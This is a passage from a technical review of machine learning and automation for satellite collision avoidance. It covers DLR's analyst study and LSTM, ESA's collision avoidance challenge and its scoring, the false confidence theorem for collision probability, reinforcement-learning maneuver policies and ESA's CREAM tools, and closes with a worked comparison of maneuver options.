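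The team proposed using such combined decisions as the correct answers for training software. The results make that risky, because the "correct" answer depends on who is on the panel. The method is more convincing as a way to find conjunctions that experts disagree on, so that people can examine them separately.

### Copying each analyst with rules

The team then wrote a set of rules for each analyst. Analyst 6 needed only one: maneuver if Pc exceeded 1 in 1,000 in any of the last three messages. Analyst 2 needed three:

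- maneuver if the miss distance is below 150 meters;
- maneuver if Pc has risen significantly to more than 8 in 100,000 and the miss distance is below 500 meters;
- maneuver if Pc exceeded 1 in 10,000 in any of the last three messages and the miss distance is below 1 kilometer.

Every set of rules reproduced all 30 of its analyst's decisions, but Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules were essentially overfitted, meaning they matched these cases too closely to be reliable on others. Analyst 6 chose "go" only once and Analyst 5 only five times, so the team had little to generalize from. One of Analyst 5's rules is to maneuver when the uncertainty along the path is very large and Pc has recently been above 1 in 10,000. This rule captures the analyst's worry that Pc might rise with better tracking, but leaves out the objection to costly burns.

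Such rules give consistent answers and an operator can read them, but each analyst needed a separate set. The team concluded that one set would be unlikely to suit every operator.

### A neural network trained on simulated encounters

DLR originally planned to train software on human decisions. In the workshop talk *AI for Collision Avoidance*, Ravi, Zollo and colleagues (2023) described giving the same conjunctions to several analysts at the German Space Operations Center and singling out the ones the analysts disagreed on. Later that year, in *AI for Satellite Collision Avoidance*, Ravi, Zollo and Fiedler (2023) used analysts' decisions on 200 conjunctions as training data. In their abstract for the 2025 study, Ravi and colleagues still planned to build on a network trained with those decisions.

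The team eventually switched to simulated conjunctions because this kind of network needs thousands of examples, and analysts would have taken too long to label that many. As a result, the network learned to predict how closely two objects would pass rather than what an analyst would do.

The simulation contained 8,000 encounters in low orbit. Half were "collisions," defined as passes within 50 meters, and half were misses of up to 500 meters. The team fixed the true positions at closest approach, traced both orbits back 65 hours and simulated observations from 25 ground sensors. An orbit-estimation program turned the observations into nine CDMs per encounter. The network's input was three of these CDMs, the last from about 1.5 days before closest approach.

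The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward as it processes a sequence, so it can respond to trends across messages. The team trained it on 6,400 encounters and tested it on the other 1,600.

The LSTM classified 88 percent of the test encounters correctly. It flagged 93 percent of the collisions (its recall), and 84 percent of the encounters it flagged were collisions (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect, was 0.88.

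On the same test, the rule-based copies of the analysts had F1 scores of 0.41 to 0.62. Their precision of 0.79 to 0.87 was similar to the LSTM's, but they found only 28 to 51 percent of the collisions. This does not show that the network is better than the analysts, because the network had trained on thousands of encounters from the same simulation, while the team had fitted the rules to 30 conjunctions of a different kind. Ravi and colleagues point out this difference.

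They are less convincing when they suggest using the rules as a first filter to remove conjunctions unlikely to become critical. Above all, a filter must not discard real dangers, and these rules would have discarded about half to nearly three-quarters of the simulated collisions. Later messages might have brought some of them back, but the study did not test that.

The LSTM also made little use of Pc. When the team blanked out one input at a time, removing the radial separation or the separation across the path hurt performance most, while removing Pc hardly mattered. Ravi and colleagues had defined a collision by distance, so the network's reliance on distance, which they call promising, reflects their definition. Much of the information in Pc also remained available after its removal, because Pc is calculated from the separations and uncertainties.

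Finally, the team ran the network on the 30 conjunctions that the analysts had judged. Its F1 agreement with individual analysts was only 0.22 to 0.53, and Ravi and colleagues concluded that its decisions were very different from theirs. But the analysts differed from each other just as much. For the five pairs in the table above, the same score ranges from 0, for Analysts 1 and 6, to 0.63, for Analysts 4 and 5. By this measure, the network would not be an outlier in the group. That would not make its decisions right, because nobody knows the correct answers for those 30 cases.

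### How many alarms would be real

The network's precision of 0.84 depends on a test set in which half the encounters were collisions. Real collisions are extremely rare, so a much smaller share of its alarms would be correct in operation.

By its published scores, the network caught about 744 of the 800 collisions in the test set. Its precision of 0.84 implies that it also raised about 142 false alarms among the 800 non-collisions, a false-alarm rate of nearly 18 percent.

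If 1 conjunction in 10,000 is a collision, a million conjunctions would include 100 collisions. The network would flag 93 of them, along with about 177,000 of the 999,900 misses, so only about 1 alarm in 1,900 would be real.

| Share of conjunctions that are collisions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test set) | about 5 in 6 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,900 |
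| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 190,000 |

As for the second row, if objects crossed at random points within 500 meters of a satellite, only 1 percent would pass within 50 meters. So even if every real conjunction were as close as the simulated ones, most alarms would be false.

Operators already accept worse odds than one real alarm in 1,900. If Pc is accurate, maneuvering at exactly the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 prevents one collision per 10,000 burns. Suppose a million conjunctions all have that Pc. An operator who followed the threshold would maneuver a million times and prevent 100 collisions. An operator who followed the network would maneuver about 177,000 times and prevent 93, which means 82 percent fewer burns but seven more collisions.

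Whether that would be a good exchange depends on the consequences of a burn and of a collision. It would also require the network to perform equally well on conjunctions with identical Pc values, which is unlikely because Pc already accounts for the separations and uncertainties the network relies on. If all the Pc values are equal and accurate, the network can distinguish collisions from misses only by using something Pc leaves out, such as the trend over several messages.

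Other differences between the simulation and real operations may make the 18 percent rate too high or too low. All the simulated misses were within 500 meters, but ordinary screening also flags objects that will pass many kilometers away. Those are easier to recognize as harmless, so the false-alarm rate could be much lower on everyday warnings.

But real orbits are less predictable than the simulated ones, which contained no unmodeled forces. *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence* (Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith, 2025) describes a conjunction that seemed to have resolved itself within a day. Two days later, solar activity changed the predicted orbits and the conjunction reappeared, leaving one day to plan a maneuver. A network trained without such changes might miss real dangers as well as raise more false alarms.

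The definition of a collision matters too. Two objects with a combined radius of 10 meters do not touch if they pass 40 meters apart. If the close passes were spread evenly over a disk 50 meters in radius, about 1 in 25 would end in contact. The calculation above applies to physical collisions only if the network detects them as reliably as it detects passes within 50 meters.

A later master's thesis supervised at DLR, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Risk Assessment and Maneuver Decision-Making for Satellite Conjunctions* (Cozzolino, 2025), addresses the quality of the simulated data. Cozzolino trained five neural networks on synthetic encounters, with a different amount of error in the CDMs for each network. This could show how quickly performance falls as data get worse. The public abstract, which DLR posted in February 2026, describes the results as promising but gives no scores.

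DLR does not appear to have published a larger comparison of analysts. On its collision avoidance web page, which has figures from April 2026, DLR still says that many organizations rely on people for the go/no-go decision. DLR also describes a new tool there for a different problem, the first hours after an object breaks up in orbit, when trackers have not yet cataloged the fragments and operators receive no CDMs about them.

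### What counts as a correct decision

Testing a go/no-go system requires known correct answers, which real conjunctions rarely provide. In an extended abstract for the NASA paper, Mashiku and Newman (2025) write that no data set of real collisions exists for training such systems. In the closest encounters on record, operators moved the satellite if it could maneuver, so nobody could observe what would have happened if it had stayed on course.

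Waiting for the outcome would not solve the problem either. Suppose an analyst declines to maneuver at a Pc of 1 in 1,000 and the objects miss. They would have missed 999 times out of 1,000 anyway, so the miss is almost no evidence of whether the decision was right. Even a collision would not prove the analyst wrong if the Pc beforehand had been 1 in 10 million.

Mashiku and colleagues ran into this shortage of examples when they tested several machine-learning methods on about 450,000 historical NASA records. Only 27 of the 782 events in one of their data sets were high-risk. Their LSTM predicted miss distances about 1.8 days before closest approach, with an average error of 211 meters and a maximum of 2,480 meters. That average error is about four times the 50-meter limit that separated a collision from a miss in the DLR simulation. The two networks had different tasks, but the comparison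 suggests that real messages may not support such a fine distinction so early.

A simpler NASA network that classified conjunctions by risk improved on ordinary Pc thresholds, but the gain was "extremely marginal." Mashiku and colleagues concluded that machine learning was not ready to make these decisions, partly because operators could not see the reasons behind a network's answer. They suggested using machine learning to pick the conjunctions that deserve an analyst's attention. Two of the five organizations in Ravi's survey envisioned a similar role for it.

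A decision can also be judged by whether it made sense given the information and costs at the time. If a burn would remove the whole risk, maneuvering is worthwhile when Pc multiplied by the cost of a collision exceeds the cost of the burn. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 then implies that a collision costs 10,000 times as much as a maneuver, and a threshold of 1 in 1,000 implies a ratio of 1,000. Analyst 6's employer and the other organizations could therefore all be right if their satellites differ in value or their maneuvers differ in cost. But costs do not explain why Analysts 3 and 4, who maneuvered about equally often, mostly chose different conjunctions.

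An ESA-funded project applies this approach more fully. In a June 2026 talk, *Collision Avoidance Decision Making Based on Risk and Consequence Metrics*, Colombo, Ramírez Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) presented prototype software that chooses whether to maneuver, not to maneuver, or to wait. It estimates which option has the best expected result, based on the debris a collision would create, the value of the orbital slot and the maneuvers other operators would have to make.

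Including "wait" as an answer removes one flaw of a yes-or-no survey, and a formula would apply the same standard to every conjunction. But someone still has to decide how much fuel or observing time to give up to protect other operators from debris. Two organizations that enter different values into the formula will get different recommendations from the same CDM.

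## ESA's machine-learning competition and the validation of risk predictions

The 30 conjunctions that Ravi and colleagues showed their analysts came from the Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge, a competition that ESA opened in October 2019. Entrants had to predict the probability of collision (Pc) that ESA would calculate from the last conjunction data message (CDM), using only the CDMs issued at least two days before the time of closest approach (TCA). With a reliable forecast, an analyst could skip a maneuver when Pc was about to fall sharply, or prepare one earlier when it was about to rise. A forecast is also easier to score than a go/no-go decision, because it can be compared with the Pc from the last message.

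### The data and the scoring rule

*Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 199,082 CDMs from 15,321 conjunctions, which ESA collected between 2015 and 2019. Each conjunction had 13 messages on average, each with 103 attributes. Most conjunctions turned out to be harmless. The final Pc was 10⁻³⁰ or lower in 9,505 of them and 1 in 10,000 or higher in only 30.

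Thirty cases are too few to learn from, so ESA classed all 515 conjunctions with a final Pc of at least 1 in a million as high-risk. This cutoff is well below the thresholds at which ESA would maneuver its missions in low orbit, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Its analysts typically began watching a conjunction at a tenth of the mission's maneuver threshold.

The scoring rule combined two measures. One was the mean squared error of the predicted Pc on a logarithmic scale, so predicting 1 in 10,000 when the final value was 1 in 100,000 counted as an error of 1. Only conjunctions that ended as high-risk entered this average. The other measure was F2, a relative of the F1 score that gives more weight to finding the dangerous cases than to avoiding false alarms. With precision p and recall q,

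F2 = 5pq / (4p + q)

score = mean squared error / F2

Lower scores were better. Teams had to discover for themselves that the rule rewarded reporting a value just under 1 in a million whenever they expected a low final Pc. If they were right, the exact number did not matter, and if they were wrong, this value kept the error as small as possible.

### Repeating the latest value

Over two months, 96 teams submitted 862 entries. Uriot and colleagues compared them with two simple baselines. One predicted 1 in 100,000 for every conjunction and scored 2.5, which 38 teams beat. The other repeated the latest known Pc, replacing anything below 1 in a million with a value just under that threshold. It scored 0.694, and only 12 teams did better.

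| Entry | Score | Mean squared error | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest Pc repeated | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| 1st, sesc | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| 2nd, dietmarw | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
| 3rd, Magpies | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |
| 10th, Spacemeister | 0.649 | 0.479 | 0.738 |

The winning score was 20 percent lower than the baseline's because the winner made smaller errors on high-risk conjunctions. Based on the root mean squared error, its predictions for these were typically off by a factor of about 4.3, compared with 5.2 for the baseline. The winner was slightly worse than the baseline at separating high-risk from low-risk conjunctions, as measured by F2. Four of the top ten teams had a lower F2 than the baseline.

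The winning team, sesc, first tried automated machine learning, which did well on the training data and badly on the test data. It then wrote a short list of rules. If the latest Pc was just under 1 in a million, the team predicted a value just over 1 in a million. If the latest Pc was between about 1 in 20 million and 1 in 2.5 million, the team predicted 1 in 100,000. A conjunction that currently looked safer could therefore get a higher predicted Pc, which would be strange to show an analyst. The approach made sense under the scoring rule, which measured the size of an error only when the conjunction ended as high-risk.

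The team also tried a rule that classed a conjunction as low-risk whenever the other object was a satellite rather than debris. This improved the score in some combinations. The same rule would have classed the September 2019 conjunction between Aeolus and Starlink 44 as low-risk, although ESA had calculated a collision risk of 1 in 1,000.

Magpies, a single researcher, relied more on machine learning. The researcher kept the latest Pc whenever it was already high and trained neural networks to identify the low values that would rise. Only 23 such cases in the training data met the test conditions, so the researcher used networks that learn from fewer examples by comparing pairs of conjunctions.

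### Why the data were hard to learn from

ESA wanted the test set to contain useful operational cases, so it required each test conjunction to have at least one message from two or more days before the time of closest approach and a last message from within the final day. Only 216 of the 515 high-risk conjunctions qualified, and ESA put 150 of them in the test set. High-risk cases made up about 7 percent of the test conjunctions but only 0.8 percent of the training conjunctions that met the same conditions.

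The difference affected even the rule of repeating the latest Pc, which involves no learning. Its F2 was 0.41 on the training data and 0.74 on the test data, partly because precision rises when dangerous cases are more common. The same base-rate effect made the network in the DLR study look better than it was. A team could not tell from its training results whether a change had improved its model. The satellites also flew at different altitudes, among different amounts of debris, and some missions accounted for a far larger share of the high-risk cases in the test data than in the training data.

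Many teams used the competition's public ranking as a guide. In a survey of 22 teams, 30 percent, including the winner, said they had used trial and error to find out which test conjunctions were high-risk. The winner's last improvement was a manual adjustment of this kind.

Some conjunctions may have been unpredictable from the messages alone. The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk cases and raised the same 62 false alarms. In these cases Pc jumped between extremes without a visible trend, and the positions and velocities were unusually uncertain. Two-thirds of the surveyed teams had stopped treating the messages as a time series and used only the latest message or summary statistics. Uriot and colleagues suggest that the earlier messages may add almost nothing to the latest one.

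### What later models achieved

After the competition, Uriot and colleagues trained 5,000 models, each combining many small decision trees. Only one beat the baseline's score on both the training and test data, and its test score was 1.4 percent better. They then randomly split the eligible conjunctions into training and test sets 10,000 times, keeping the share of high-risk cases equal in both sets, and trained a million models.

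With a fifth of the data reserved for testing, the models had an average F2 of 0.607, compared with 0.600 for the baseline of repeating the latest collision probability (Pc). The winning team's rules had fitted one unusual test set in the competition, where they beat this baseline, but they averaged only 0.516 on the same splits as the models.

Uriot and colleagues call the 1.3 percent gain the strongest evidence so far that machine learning can find general patterns in these data. That is reasonable, although their significance test treats the random divisions of the data as independent when they all reuse the same conjunctions. They also argue that even a 1 percent gain could be transformative, which is hard to accept because the rise of 0.008 in F2 amounts to less than one extra detection among the about 43 high-risk cases in each test.

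The models' most useful input was the latest Pc, followed by the factor by which the covariance would have to be scaled for Pc to reach its maximum. That factor measures dilution, so the models apparently learned that a diluted Pc is likely to change.

Ravi and colleagues list later networks that forecast Pc and covariance values, and others that filter or classify conjunctions. NASA's experiments with its own records produced only a marginal gain over ordinary thresholds, which is consistent with the small improvement in the ESA data.

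### Why a good forecast does not validate Pc

The competition treated ESA's final calculated collision probability (Pc) as the correct answer, so even a perfect entry would only have given analysts that figure two days early. If the covariance in the last conjunction data message was too small, the final Pc was wrong, but a model that predicted it exactly still received full credit. A model could also receive credit for predicting a Pc that stayed low because the debris was not tracked well enough to raise it.

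The data could not reveal such errors through actual collisions. Even if each of the 30 most dangerous conjunctions had a Pc of 1 in 1,000 and all the others were at the top of their published risk bands, the expected number of collisions in the whole collection would be below 0.05. If all those Pc values were ten times too low, the expected number would still be below 0.5, and the most likely result would be no collision. ESA had also removed the messages that preceded avoidance maneuvers, leaving fewer of the cases its analysts had considered most dangerous.

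### The false confidence theorem

*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* argues that Pc can mislead even if the covariance is correct. The theorem applies to methods that spread probability over the possible values of something fixed but unknown, such as the true positions of two objects. For any such method, there is a false statement to which the method will almost always assign a high probability.

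The proof uses a very small region around the true position. The probability is spread over a much larger area, so little of it falls inside the region. The method therefore gives a high probability to the false statement that the true position is outside the region. Such a small region would not matter in many fields, but it matters here because the disk that represents a collision is such a region when two objects are on a collision course.

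Probabilities must also add up to 1, so a low probability of collision means a high probability of safety. The Dempster-Shafer method, by contrast, can leave part of a belief undecided.

For a given uncertainty σ, Pc is highest when the predicted miss distance is zero, where it equals approximately R²/2σ². If two objects have a combined radius R of 10 meters, Pc cannot reach a maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000 when σ is more than about 707 meters, even if they are heading for a direct hit.

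| σ | Highest possible Pc | Chance that Pc exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 200 | 98% |
| 200 m | 1 in 800 | 92% |
| 500 m | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 | 0% |
| 2,000 m | 1 in 80,000 | 0% |

The last column follows from the tracking errors, which make the predicted miss distance d differ from its true value of zero. In this symmetrical case, exp(−d²/2σ²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the chance of overlooking the collision is the threshold divided by the highest possible Pc. At σ = 500 meters, that is 1 in 10,000 divided by 1 in 5,000, or one half.

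In the first row, the analyst will always calculate at least a 99.5 percent chance of safety, even though the objects are about to collide. When the uncertainty is above about 700 meters, no set of observations could raise Pc above the threshold. The paper reports the same pattern for a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA's conjunction program used at the time to mark high-risk events. At that threshold, the program would recognize 91 percent of direct hits when the uncertainty was ten times the combined radius, 65 percent at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times.

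These chances apply at a single moment. If tracking improves before the decision, the same conjunction moves up the table. Collecting more data is therefore usually the sensible response, as the paper also notes. The danger is greatest for objects whose uncertainty is still large when the operator has to decide.

### The case for a workable threshold

NASA's analysts also avoid treating Pc as the literal probability of a collision. The critics themselves say that the analysts use it as a test statistic, comparing it with a cutoff that they adjust using past conjunctions to get acceptable error rates. But the critics argue that no single cutoff can give the same error rate for every conjunction, because the chance of detection depends on σ.

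A variable cutoff would solve that problem but would require maneuvers even when the predicted miss was large. To catch 95 percent of direct hits, the operator would have to set the cutoff at one-twentieth of the highest Pc possible for a given σ. In the example, that is 1 in 16,000 at σ = 200 meters and 1 in 1.6 million at σ = 2,000 meters. The operator would then maneuver whenever the predicted miss was less than about 2.45σ, which is 490 meters in the first case and 4.9 kilometers in the second.

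That is almost the same as the 95 percent ellipse rule that Hejduk and colleagues tried on NASA's records. The rule flagged more than seven times as many diluted conjunctions as ordinary Pc did. They defended the ordinary threshold on the practical grounds that burns carry risks too and should follow positive evidence of danger.

The critics propose a still wider margin, with a maneuver whenever ellipsoids of four standard deviations around the two objects overlap. If the errors follow the assumed bell-shaped distribution, this would limit collisions to 0.227 percent of conjunctions even if every conjunction were a collision course, so the real rate would be far lower. But the rule would require even more burns than the 95 percent ellipse, or more tracking to avoid the extra burns.

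The two sides judge Pc by different standards, one by its average accuracy across many conjunctions and the other by its accuracy for a single pair. Among all conjunctions with a Pc of 1 in 100,000, about one in 100,000 may end in a collision, so the number can be accurate on average even though it is falsely reassuring for the one pair that is on a collision course. An operator with limited fuel and staff wants to prevent as many collisions as possible per burn, which favors judging Pc by its average accuracy and therefore using a threshold. This practical defense works only if the covariances are about right. The theorem is still a good reason never to label a diluted Pc "safe" on an analyst's screen.

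### Ways to test a recommender

Analysts can check covariances without waiting for a collision by comparing each predicted position with a more accurate orbit computed afterward. In the encounter plane, the true position should fall inside the one-sigma ellipse in 39 percent of cases, the two-sigma ellipse in 86.5 percent and the three-sigma ellipse in 98.9 percent. If it falls outside more often, the covariance is too small.

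Such errors can make the risk look far too small. In the earlier example with a predicted miss of 200 meters, an uncertainty of 50 meters gave a Pc of about 7 in a million. If the real uncertainty is 100 meters, Pc should be about 7 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher and above the threshold.

An operator often has a precise orbit for its own satellite but rarely for the debris. Srinivas, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a related problem when they estimated uncertainties from public orbit data in *Scalable LEO Conjunction Screening using Adaptive Synthetic-Covariance Thresholds*. They compared each object's newest orbit with up to eight earlier ones, but the same prediction model had produced all the trajectories, so an error common to them could cancel out. They therefore describe the result as a measure of disagreement between orbit estimates, which can be small even when all the estimates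 are wrong.

Historical replay, in which developers run the software on old messages, can show how many maneuvers the software would have recommended, how much fuel they would have used and how often Pc later fell, but not which burns would have prevented a collision. If the satellite had made a recommended burn, it would have left the path that the later messages describe. ESA's collection also ended in 2019, so it includes very little of today's satellite traffic.

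Simulation provides the outcomes that real data lack, so developers can count the collisions a model misses, as Ravi and colleagues did. But the designer chooses the sensor errors, the forces on the satellites and the share of encounters that are dangerous. The DLR team, for example, gave its simulated radars random errors of 15 meters. Success in such a simulation therefore shows only that a model can handle those conditions, although failure probably means it is not ready for use.

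Developers can also run the software in parallel with analysts. The software produces a recommendation for every live conjunction, but analysts still make the decisions, preferably before seeing the recommendation so that it does not influence them. This is the best way to discover late messages, corrupted inputs and awkward cases that nobody thought to simulate. It can also show how much work the software would save. But when the software and an analyst disagree, the comparison does not show which is right.

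Parallel running also takes a long time to produce evidence about rare cases. ESA's data contain about seven conjunctions a year that ended with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000, not counting those that analysts removed by maneuvering. To show with 95 percent confidence that software misses fewer than 1 in 100 such conjunctions, an operator would need to see it catch about 300 in a row, which would take more than 40 years at that rate. The operator of a large constellation could collect the cases much sooner. In the meantime, developers can limit the danger by giving software authority in stages, as NASA did with on-board software in its Starling test.

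### Software that learns when to maneuver

Two recent projects trained software to choose actions rather than forecast Pc. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

Ferrara and colleagues treated a conjunction as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The software could wait or maneuver at each of 21 steps, roughly the number of updates in a week. Its inputs were the miss distance, the uncertainty in the debris's position along its path, and whether the satellite had already maneuvered. The penalty combined fuel use and risk, with fuel weighted at 25 percent in the standard setting. The risk part depended only on whether the final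 Pc was above or below a threshold.

They tested the policy on ESA's competition data and on 1,000 synthetic conjunctions, and compared it with a rule that always waits until 24 hours before TCA. On the historical data, for a simulated 300-kilogram satellite, the policy used an average of 3.1 grams of propellant per maneuver and the fixed rule 4.7 grams. Dividing the published fuel totals by these averages gives roughly 225 maneuvers for the policy and 130 for the rule. On the synthetic data, the figures are about 320 and 235. The policy therefore moved the satellite much more often than the rule did. Each extra maneuver would require another screening, interrupt the mission and possibly involve a call to a different operator.

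According to the paper's abstract, the policy kept collision risk at or below the fixed rule's level. But in the paper's own tests with different weights for fuel and risk, the policy maneuvered less often than the fixed rule in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones.

"High-risk" again refers to the final Pc. The policy receives the same reward whether the final Pc is low because the debris is poorly tracked or because the objects are clearly going to miss, so it has the same dilution problem. The synthetic conjunctions cannot correct this, because Ferrara and colleagues generated them from patterns in the ESA messages and did not simulate real collisions.

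The model also leaves out much of what makes early maneuvers difficult. It treats miss distance and uncertainty as independent, ignores drag and assumes that the new path creates no further conjunctions. It also assumes that every satellite has a powerful chemical thruster, although Ferrara and colleagues note that satellites in low orbit typically use weaker ones. The results support the idea that some early burns use less fuel, but they do not show that an operator could safely let this software choose them.

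In *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta (2026) trained software to steer a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, through fields of real and simulated debris. Training rewarded the software for surviving, keeping a sufficient projected miss distance and saving fuel. It avoided a collision in 97.5 percent of 1,000 simulated episodes, compared with 20.7 percent for a rule-based controller and 27.5 percent for a planner that used instantaneous burns.

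All three controllers faced the same situations, and the developers published their simulator, so others can repeat the comparison. But the conventional methods failed in more than 70 percent of episodes, which casts doubt on the test. According to the paper, manual and partly automated methods were largely adequate until recently. The conventional methods in the test must have been either much weaker than the ones operators use or exposed to far more danger than a real satellite faces.

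The 97.5 percent figure also cannot be compared with a maneuver threshold. It means 25 collisions in 1,000 episodes, and nobody can convert that into a yearly risk without knowing how often a real satellite would face such an episode. The simulator includes the gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon, which suits a geostationary orbit. In low orbits, where most conjunctions occur, changes in atmospheric drag are a major source of uncertainty, so the result cannot be applied there without new tests.

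Automated screening is easier to check than a go/no-go decision, because a slower search can supply a reference list of every pair of objects that could come close, whereas no such reference exists for the decision. Srinivas and colleagues replaced a fixed altitude margin of 50 kilometers with one based on the uncertainty in each object's orbit. For 33,791 objects, this cut the pairs needing further study from 228.6 million to 162.8 million, and the method kept every close approach in two separately computed reference sets. Those sets were also predictions, so matching them does not rule out errors in the orbits themselves.

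## ESA's CREAM program and tools that propose maneuvers

ESA ran its machine-learning competition as groundwork for a larger program, Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM). Analysts do more than forecast the probability of collision (Pc), so CREAM also set out to automate the advice on whether to maneuver, the design of the burn, the agreement between operators on who moves, and the delivery of late commands to the satellite. By mid-2026 its developers had ground software for most of this, but they said trials alongside real operations and a demonstration in orbit were still to come.

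### What ESA set out to automate

ESA's member states funded CREAM in November 2019, two months after the Aeolus maneuver. Flohrer, Merz and colleagues report in *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* that the program received €3 million of the roughly €435 million pledged to ESA's space safety work. That was too little for the demonstration mission ESA had proposed, so ESA postponed it.

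ESA's team saw two main burdens in the existing process. Experts had to be available around the clock, and operators had to reserve extra ground-station time in case they needed to send a maneuver. The team wanted software to do more of the work and people to decide later. A later decision uses better tracking data, so operators would prepare fewer maneuvers that turn out to be unnecessary, which is what ESA means when it says CREAM should reduce false alerts.

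The work began in three areas. The first was software to support the go/no-go decision and design the maneuver, including for satellites that have weak electric thrusters or can only change their drag. The second was coordination between operators, including rules for deciding who moves that everyone could accept as simple and fair. The third was late commanding, which means finding ways to send commands to a satellite when little time is left.

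Late commanding matters because a satellite in low orbit is out of contact with its ground stations for much of the time. If the last contact comes six hours before the time of closest approach (TCA), the operator has to decide by then, even though more data might arrive later. *Advancing Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Cerrada, Cabral and colleagues) proposes fitting a satellite with a terminal for the Iridium communications network, so that controllers can reach it when no ground station is in view. GMV, the Spanish company that leads much of CREAM, describes a study of another route, through the return link of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites (GMV, 2024).

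Deciding late also requires a larger burn, and satellites with electric thrusters may not be able to wait. Cerrada and colleagues point out that these thrusters need time to warm up and then take hours to complete a maneuver that a chemical thruster finishes in minutes.

### What exists so far

The most developed part of CREAM is AutoCA, GMV's software for operators on the ground. It groups conjunction data messages (CDMs) into events, calculates Pc and uses machine learning to predict how the next messages will change. If the risk is high enough, it designs a maneuver within limits the operator has entered for the satellite, the mission and the ground stations. It can return several solutions, and it checks that the chosen plan lowers the risk.

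The machine-learning part deserves some caution. In the ESA competition data, the best later models were about 1 percent better than a forecast that repeats the latest Pc. ESA's project page for AutoCA describes training the software on past decisions and lists the lack of historical data as the biggest challenge. Even with more data, developers would have to choose whose decisions the software should copy, since the six analysts in Ravi and colleagues' study often disagreed.

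A companion system, AutoSTM, handles conjunctions between two active satellites. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes how it filters events, identifies who is responsible for each satellite, evaluates the proposed maneuvers and guides the operators through a negotiation. If the operators disagree, they can turn to a mediator. Such a system might have kept SpaceX informed as the risk to Aeolus grew. But a mediator would have to answer within hours, and the published descriptions do not specify who would fill that role.

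In August 2025, ESA's *CREAM* (2025) announced that the project had entered a phase of ground tests and in-orbit demonstrations, although the same article described the system as a ground-based prototype and said the demonstrations were still in preparation. In February 2026, GMV (2026) announced a new contract to combine the ground components into one system ready for "shadow operations," in which operators run the software alongside their normal process without acting on its advice. Gugeanu's abstract for a talk in July 2026 described those operations as still to come.

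GMV has also written software that would handle the whole collision avoidance process on board the satellite. *OCAD* (Forte, 2026), a set of slides from the same month, describes a payload of less than 8 kilograms that includes this software and that GMV was preparing to test on the ground with two simulated satellites.

The developers do not use the four modes of authority, but their descriptions fit them fairly well.

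| Part of CREAM | What it does | State in 2025–2026 | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCA | assesses risk and proposes burns | ground prototype, shadow operations planned | approval |
| AutoSTM | helps operators agree on who moves | ground prototype, shadow operations planned | approval, with mediation |
| Late command link | carries a late command or an abort | design studies | none of its own, but it makes a veto practical |
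| On-board software | assesses risk, designs the burn and orders it | ground testbed in development | automatic, with an abort link in one design |

The proposed demonstration satellite would be a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units, and could launch in 2028. It would test both the ground and on-board software. Most of the experiments would stop before firing the thrusters, and engineers on the ground would simulate the other satellite in the coordination tests. The mission could show that the software runs in orbit and that commands and aborts arrive in time. Because the designers sensibly did not want to put the satellite in real danger, the mission could not show that the software makes good decisions in the difficult cases.

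It is uncertain whether the CREAM satellite will fly. In *ESA Space Safety Programme*, Verspieren (2025) listed CREAM among the core technologies ESA proposed for its next funding period, but did not list a CREAM satellite among the mission studies. A month earlier, ESA had said it was preparing both a dedicated CREAM mission and flights as a guest payload on other satellites.

### Choosing between maneuver options

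To compare several maneuvers proposed by a tool, the analyst needs to know the time, size and direction of each burn, the resulting Pc, the fuel it would use and how long it would interrupt the mission. The analyst also needs to know whether the new path creates other conjunctions. A burn to return to the original orbit may use more fuel and prolong the interruption.

The following invented example starts from the 200-meter case in the earlier table, which has a Pc of about 8 in 10,000. It assumes that the position uncertainty stays the same and that the whole shift adds to the miss distance. The satellite weighs 500 kilograms and has a chemical thruster with an exhaust speed of about 2.2 kilometers per second. The propellant needed is roughly the satellite's mass times Δv divided by the exhaust speed. All three burns push the satellite forward along its path.

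| | Large early burn | Small early burn | Late burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before TCA | 12 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Change in speed (Δv) | 6 mm/s | 4 mm/s | 16 mm/s |
| New miss distance | 980 m | 720 m | 720 m |
| Pc of the original conjunction | 8 in a billion | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Propellant | 1.4 g | 0.9 g | 3.7 g |
| Imaging time lost | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | none |
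| Highest Pc of a new conjunction | 6 in 100,000 | below 1 in 10 million | below 1 in 10 million |

A tool that sorted the options by the Pc of the original conjunction would put the large early burn first. That burn passes both of NASA's tests because it brings the original Pc below 3 in a million and creates no conjunction with a Pc above 1 in 10,000. But it moves the satellite close to another object, and the total risk is about 30 times that of the small early burn. The small burn leaves a higher Pc for the original conjunction, but it also passes both tests, uses less propellant and loses no more imaging time.

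The choice between the small early burn and the late burn is harder. The late burn uses four times as much propellant, but the difference is less than three grams. It saves 90 minutes of imaging and gives the analyst time to see at least one more CDM, which might show that no burn is needed. But if the thruster fails three hours before TCA, there may be no time for a second attempt. The analyst would also have to send the plan for screening well before the burn, while still deciding whether to carry it out.

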